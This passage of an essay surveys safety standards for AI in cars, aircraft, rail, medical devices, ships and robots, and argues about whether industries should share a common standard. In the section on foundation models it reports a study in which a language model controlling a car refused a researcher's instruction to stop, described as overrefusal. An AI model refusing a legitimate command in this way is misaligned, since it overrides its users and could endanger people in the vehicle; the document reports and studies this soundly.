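The EU AI Act contains no figures for what is appropriate. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards with the technical detail, and a product that meets them would be presumed to comply with the Act. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. That August, *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) reported that a standard on classifying AI methods was still being drafted and that one on transparency terminology was awaiting approval. Because the harmonised standards have to suit software that ranks job applicants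 as well as safety components in machines, they can hardly specify how often a system may fail to detect a person near a robot.

Cars, aircraft, trains and ships were never directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for each sector. In 2026, amendments to the Act put machinery in a similar position, after manufacturers complained that they would have to satisfy two overlapping laws. Requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now come through the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission can add health and safety rules to it.

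The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It is unclear how far this phrase covers networks whose parameters stay fixed after training. If it excludes them, the makers of some such networks could assess their own products. Otherwise, the outside body will have to assess these networks without a finished standard for doing so.

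### Rail, medical, process, nuclear and marine systems

Other industries mostly rely on older software standards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) found that the standards for rail, process plants and machinery restricted AI as much as IEC 61508 did, and that the nuclear standard IEC 60880 ruled it out for the most critical functions. This survey is several years old and relies on the broad reading of the entry on AI in IEC 61508. Even on the narrower reading, a railway company would not know what evidence it needs to show that a network for detecting people on the track is safe.

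Medical devices have a general software standard, IEC 62304, and regulators can approve planned changes to a network in advance, as the FDA does. Standards work on AI is often much narrower. The proposals that ISO listed in February 2026 include requirements for assessing AI that analyses dental X-rays. A separate standard for every use could set precise limits, but covering medicine this way would take a very long time. Manufacturers also face different national systems for classifying devices by risk, with three classes in the United States and four in Canada.

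The shipping industry has begun to write documents specifically for the navigation of autonomous ships. In spring 2026, ISO (2026) registered a committee draft of guidelines for developing procedures to verify autonomous navigation systems. ISO had also received a proposal for guidelines on generating test scenarios for collision avoidance. Both concern the ship's behaviour, which engineers can test whether or not a neural network is steering.

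| Industry | Document | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | EN 50716, successor to EN 50128 | Published in 2023 | No agreed evidence for a trained network at the higher integrity levels |
| Medical | IEC 62304 for software in general | In use | Written for conventional software |
| Medical | ISO 26609 for AI that analyses dental X-rays | Proposal in February 2026 | Covers a single use |
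| Process | IEC 61511 | In use | No agreed route for a network inside the safety function, so designers keep it outside |
| Nuclear | IEC 60880 | In use | No route to approval for AI in the most critical functions |
| Marine | ISO 25934 on verifying autonomous navigation | Committee draft in spring 2026 | Guidelines only |
| Marine | ISO 25927 on collision-avoidance scenarios | Proposal in February 2026 | Guidelines only, and limited to generating tests |

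## Why no common standard exists, and whether one should

The usual explanation for the lack of a common standard is an argument with four premises.

1. A standard records methods that experts agree are sufficient.
2. For neural networks at high integrity levels, there are no such methods.
3. What counts as sufficient differs by industry.
4. The technology changes faster than committees can agree.

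If the first two explanations are true, nobody can yet write a standard for the most dangerous functions in any industry. The other two would explain why less dangerous functions have no common standard either. All four are partly true, but they better explain why a common standard would be incomplete than why none exists.

### Whether a standard has to record agreed methods

Safety standards are based on the best available practices, so they inevitably lag behind research. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) regard this lag as part of the conservatism of safety engineering. The first edition of ISO 26262, for example, long predates carmakers' interest in deep neural networks.

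But a standard can also set goals and leave the methods to the developer. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes UL 4600 as "non-prescriptive" because it does this. Robot standards often limit physical behaviour instead. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, ISO's robot standards cover collision forces, emergency stops and limits on movement. An engineer can check all of these without knowing what kind of software controls the robot.

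A safety goal is only useful if people can agree on whether a product meets it. An assessor can use a gauge to check whether a robot arm stays within a force limit. No instrument measures whether a driverless truck is safe enough, and UL 4600 leaves that decision to each company. A standard therefore needs an agreed test for each goal, even if it doesn't prescribe methods.

### Whether sufficient methods exist at high integrity levels

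*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of ways to certify machine learning, which found that no single method is sufficient at every level of danger. Formal verification, runtime monitoring and restrictions on the system's design each satisfy only some of the certification objectives. This is consistent with the limits of proof and testing for large perception networks. A combination of methods might still be sufficient, but nobody has agreed on one for a function such as pedestrian detection.

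Defenders of a common standard could object that standards for conventional software also rest on judgement. Regulators accept aircraft software because they judge that its development process makes dangerous mistakes unlikely. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) presents aviation as proof that a standard can have exact thresholds. It states that no recorded airliner crash has resulted from a failure of software developed under DO-178, and that flight control must have a failure probability of no more than $10^{-9}$ per hour. However, that limit applies to flight control as a function of the aircraft, not to the software.

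The safety record supports that judgement, but it excludes crashes in which the software worked as specified. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for example, flight control software was working as designed when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

The objection is a good one, but experts have decades of experience judging conventional flight software and very little judging neural networks. One option is to limit the standard's scope at first, as the aviation committee has done by excluding levels A and B, and to extend it as experts gain experience.

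### Whether industries need different evidence

Industries differ in what makes a system safe. An industrial robot can usually stop if something goes wrong, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A two-legged robot may fall on somebody if it switches off its motors. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the methods of machinery safety to such robots as far as possible, and calls the point where those methods stop working the "fail-passive gap". ISO is drafting a separate standard for mobile robots that have to keep their balance.

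These examples concern the fallback, but industries also differ in the failure rate they can tolerate. They can all measure that rate the same way, since the rule of three applies to both pedestrian detectors and aircraft detectors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that its statistical methods largely apply whether or not a system uses machine learning. Developers of neural networks need to take extra care over problems such as overfitting, in which a network matches its training data too closely and does worse on new data.

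Guidance from different industries also covers many of the same topics. The space industry's draft handbook, ECSS's *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook* (2023), gives advice on selecting data, training models and putting a "safety cage" around them. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), who work for a safety consultancy, argue in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* that little of the car specification is specific to cars. They recommend that other industries, such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power, use the specification until they have something better.

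A comparison by members of the aviation committee suggests less overlap. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* compared several standards and guidelines from aviation, the car industry and general industry with the committee's own draft objectives. Only three covered more than half of those objectives. Because the objectives were written for aviation, low coverage may mean only that a document has a different purpose. The committee members themselves hoped to offer their process to other industries.

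IEC 61508 is a precedent for a shared standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. TS 22440 could play the same role for AI, since BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as applicable to all types of AI technology. But aviation has always written its own software standards rather than basing them on IEC 61508, so supporters of a common standard would have to persuade the industry to adopt it.

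Differences between industries therefore justify separate limits and fallbacks, but not separate definitions of a trial, a failure or a representative data set. Even within one industry, somebody has to connect the limits to these definitions. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that developers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into measurable requirements for its AI, although they have not done so for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

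### Whether the technology moves too fast

The committees are slow. The aviation committee has been working on its standard since 2019, and ISO/IEC registered the first part of TS 22440 as a project only in May 2024. Meanwhile, developers have begun to build physical systems that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many uses, such as the language models behind chatbots. A vision-language-action model is a foundation model for robots that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements.

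Most of the current documents cover such models partly or not at all.

| Document | Types of AI covered |
|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Supervised learning only, with no learning in service |
| EASA's first rule proposal | Supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow |
| Bureau Veritas guidance note | Machine learning, but not language models or the integration of a network into a larger system |
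| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning in general |
| TS 22440, draft | All types of AI, with details on machine learning |

Unmanned Airspace reported the planned extensions to EASA's proposal. Bureau Veritas (2025), which inspects and certifies ships and industrial equipment, published its note in October 2025. Excluding larger systems leaves a serious gap, because a network in a car or ship is always part of a larger system.

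The table also shows that a document can easily apply to every kind of AI while offering little help with a particular one.

Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) report in *Embodied AI in Action*, a summary of an industry panel, that vehicle makers are moving towards end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving actions. They note that such networks are harder to interpret and therefore need more testing after development.

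If a car's braking function uses a separate pedestrian detector, engineers can require the detector to report a person at 35 metres and count how often it fails. An end-to-end network may have no output that means "pedestrian". Developers can train it to report pedestrians as well, but its braking may not depend on that report. Engineers then have to set the requirement for the whole car, for example that it must stop before reaching a person. Assessors can still test this, but they lose the evidence about which part failed and why.

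A carmaker that uses another company's language model does not choose the model's training data and cannot examine how it works internally. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) explains why this undermines existing assurance methods, which follow a model from data collection to final tests. The team includes researchers at the University of York and an engineer at Jaguar Land Rover.

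The researchers tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes a driver's spoken request, uses a language model to interpret it, and converts the answer into a command the car can carry out. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking, and compared four language models. Some answers arrived in under a tenth of a second, but some of the more capable models took many seconds, and a car travelling at 45 mph covers 60 metres in three seconds.

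One model refused a researcher's instruction to stop. Feakins and colleagues connect this to overrefusal, in which a model rejects legitimate requests because training has made it too cautious. Overrefusal that would only annoy a chatbot user could be dangerous in a car.

ISO/PAS 8800 addresses whether an AI system's behaviour matches human values and intentions, but only in a few short sections. Among other things, it suggests specifying values for the system, which developers of language models often do by giving the model written instructions. Feakins and colleagues consider this untested in safety-critical use. They also wrote a short safety argument covering delayed steering, and found that the solutions available under ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 left it incomplete.

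The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but it was not designed to estimate how often. Newer models have since replaced the four tested, so the delays may be different now, but the carmaker still lacks control over training.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by putting a safety layer around the model to limit what it is allowed to do. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) argues that such models cannot control industrial robots without certified safety mechanisms around them. Zheng and colleagues call the direct verification of general-purpose models "technically remote" and propose a gradual path. Developers would first use foundation models for work that another program can check, such as drafting specifications. They would then define what each part of a system may assume about the others, so that replacing one part does not require approving everything else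 again. They would verify foundation models directly only as the last step.

This is a good reason to think a standard could survive changes in technology. A limit on a robot's speed near people remains valid whatever model chooses its movements. But the solution depends on a reliable monitor and a safe fallback, and a humanoid robot may have no simple way to stop safely. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) adds that overcautious stops can make a robot less productive, so manufacturers have a reason to loosen the limits.

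Rapid change is therefore a stronger objection to rules about training data and network design than to rules about behaviour. Committees can also cover new technologies in separate documents, as aviation did with supplements to DO-178C, such as the one on formal methods. EASA's June 2026 draft added reinforcement learning about two years after the previous issue of its guidance. That is fast for a regulator, although the draft is still guidance, not a finished standard.

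### Institutional causes

Some of the delay comes from the process of writing standards. Committees rely on voluntary work and agreement, and the aviation document has to satisfy both SAE International and EUROCAE. In August 2025, the two organisations warned that their draft could still change because of SAE's ballots and EUROCAE's open consultations. The first ballot drew many comments, which may well have improved the text but took time to address.

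The work also needs people who understand both safety engineering and machine learning. NASA (2024) says it supplies the aviation effort with experts and research findings, and starts new research where it learns of gaps. The industry panel reported that AI developers and safety engineers often work in separate departments, and that each group needs more of the other's knowledge. Regulators have a similar problem, since inspectors who can review conventional code may have no experience assessing a network trained on a huge data set.

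Companies may also be reluctant to share data and methods. Carmakers often cannot see how a supplier built its model, according to the study of language models in cars. There is less evidence that secrecy has delayed the standards themselves, though this is plausible. A committee that wants to set a limit on the miss rate for pedestrian detectors needs to know what current detectors achieve, and a company with poor results has little reason to share them.

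Liability could give companies reasons both to support and to oppose a common standard. Li and colleagues report that companies are uncertain who would be responsible for an accident and what evidence others would accept. A clear standard could help a careful manufacturer defend itself in court. But a numerical limit could also make it easier to show that a manufacturer had fallen short, so companies may prefer general principles.

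Paid access is probably a minor cause. ISO's specification for AI in cars costs 2,750 kronor (roughly 250 euros) in Sweden, and the braking function needs three such documents. A carmaker can easily afford them, but the cost may deter students, small companies and outside critics who could find mistakes in them.

### What practitioners have said

Before most of the current drafts existed, Borg and colleagues held six workshops with engineers from Swedish companies, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker Volvo AB, to discuss networks that interpret camera images. The participants could not tell from ISO 26262 how to classify a network, what test coverage would be sufficient, or which measure of accuracy to put in the requirements.

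They also asked whether a network's mistakes could count as hardware failures. That would have given them a numerical target, which ISO 26262 sets only for hardware. The comparison is poor because a network that misses one person in a dark coat will tend to miss the next one too, while random hardware faults do not follow that pattern.

In summer 2017, the researchers also surveyed 49 practitioners, mostly from the car and aviation industries.

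| Finding | Respondents out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Machine learning in safety-critical products will be important to their organisation | 29 |
| Their organisation finds it particularly difficult to verify and validate | 29 |
| Their organisation is well prepared for it | 10 |
| Considered themselves experts in machine learning | 0 |
| Had no knowledge of machine learning | 8 |

The respondents thought simulated tests were the most promising solution. They ranked probabilistic methods last and guidelines for the development process second to last, although the current drafts consist largely of such guidelines. Researchers had concentrated on mathematical proof, control theory and probabilistic methods, so the two groups disagreed about which kind of evidence was most promising.

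The survey is old, and the researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, so it cannot represent whole industries. ISO/PAS 8800 has since specified where a neural network belongs in a car's safety process, but not how much testing is sufficient. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists an ISO project that began in June 2026 and may provide some of the missing examples.

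Newer surveys suggest that many developers work without an external standard. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), only 24 percent of 41 respondents said their system had gone through certification. Those who named a standard mentioned NASA's, a guide to computer security, or their organisation's own. The sample is small, and some of the systems may not have needed certification.

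AutoConnectedCar's *Software Defined Vehicles AI-Designed & Safety Standards Not Met & Rusty?* (2026) reports on a survey in which fewer car industry professionals than before said they had to follow ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. Interest in adopting ISO/PAS 8800 also fell. The article suggests fatigue with regulation as a reason. Companies may also be waiting for the next version, as some engineers told Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld.

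### One standard, several standards or separate approvals

Industries could share one standard, keep writing their own, or leave each regulator to decide case by case, but none of these options is best in every respect.

**Cost to suppliers.** The strongest practical argument for a common standard comes from companies that sell to several industries. Suppose a supplier sells the same camera and network to makers of cars, farm machines, robots and drones. Each industry requires 100 items of evidence, of which 60 are the same in substance. Four standards with different definitions could require 400 items, while a common standard with separate additions would require

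$$60 + 4 \times 40 = 220$$

Complying with standards is already a heavy burden within a single industry. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that computer platforms for self-driving cars must satisfy ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and a cybersecurity standard. *UGAF-ITS* (2026) finds that none of the three fits with general AI rules such as the EU's AI Act, and proposes a way to harmonise the requirements. A company that sells only one product would save less from a common standard, and might have to pay for evidence that its industry doesn't need.

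A hospital buying a robot should be able to compare products without repeating each manufacturer's safety analysis. *ARC* argues that current work on measuring robots' abilities does not produce certificates that a hospital or regulator could rely on. *Bounding the Black Box* calls for measurable thresholds in AI regulation for a similar reason. Members of the industry panel expected clearer standards to speed up adoption, because customers and regulators would know what evidence to ask for.

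Separate industry standards allow comparisons within an industry if they set common measures and limits, but ISO/PAS 8800 and the aviation draft leave developers to choose many of these. Case-by-case approval makes comparison even harder, since each agreement may use different measures and remain confidential.

The best argument against a common standard is that committees might set requirements too early and lock in the wrong ones. For this reason, Koopman defends the freedom that UL 4600 allows. Committees could easily have made this mistake with neuron coverage. If one had required 90 percent coverage in 2018, manufacturers might still be paying to reach a number that is a poor measure of how often their networks fail.

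Exact rules about behaviour can go wrong too. Li and colleagues describe a car that has to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. A standard that treated every crossing as a failure would reward the more dangerous choice. Committees can reduce this risk by setting expiry dates, as ISO does for Publicly Available Specifications, and by requiring results instead of particular techniques.

People may also trust a certificate more than the evidence justifies, as KAN's warning about gaps in European standards implies. A gap in a common standard could do more harm than a gap in one industry's standard, because every industry would repeat the same mistake. Separate committees are more likely to make different mistakes and, if they compare their work, to notice one another's.

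A weak standard could be worse than none, for instance if buyers took compliance with it as proof that a pedestrian detector was safe. But buyers can be falsely reassured without a common standard too, because manufacturers can already describe a product as safe under an internal standard that nobody else has seen.

Case-by-case approval suits new technologies because regulators can examine real evidence before they write general rules. The FAA takes this approach with the first AI products. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, which Neophytides (2026) wrote with a researcher at Boeing in Spain, recommends early contact with regulators and gradual deployment. Under case-by-case approval, however, each applicant may have to argue the same points again, which favours large companies with enough staff and time.

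The case for a common standard is stronger if the standard covers definitions, measurement and the treatment of evidence, and leaves operating conditions, fallbacks and tolerable failure rates to each industry. Suppliers would keep most of the savings, and people could compare results. This division would also limit the damage if one industry chose a bad threshold.

Case-by-case approval would still make sense for foundation models and for functions at the highest integrity levels, where experts have too little experience to agree on what evidence is sufficient. Regulators should publish the evidence they accepted and the reasons for their decision, with trade secrets removed, so that the next applicant and the committee that has to turn such cases into a standard can learn from the approval.
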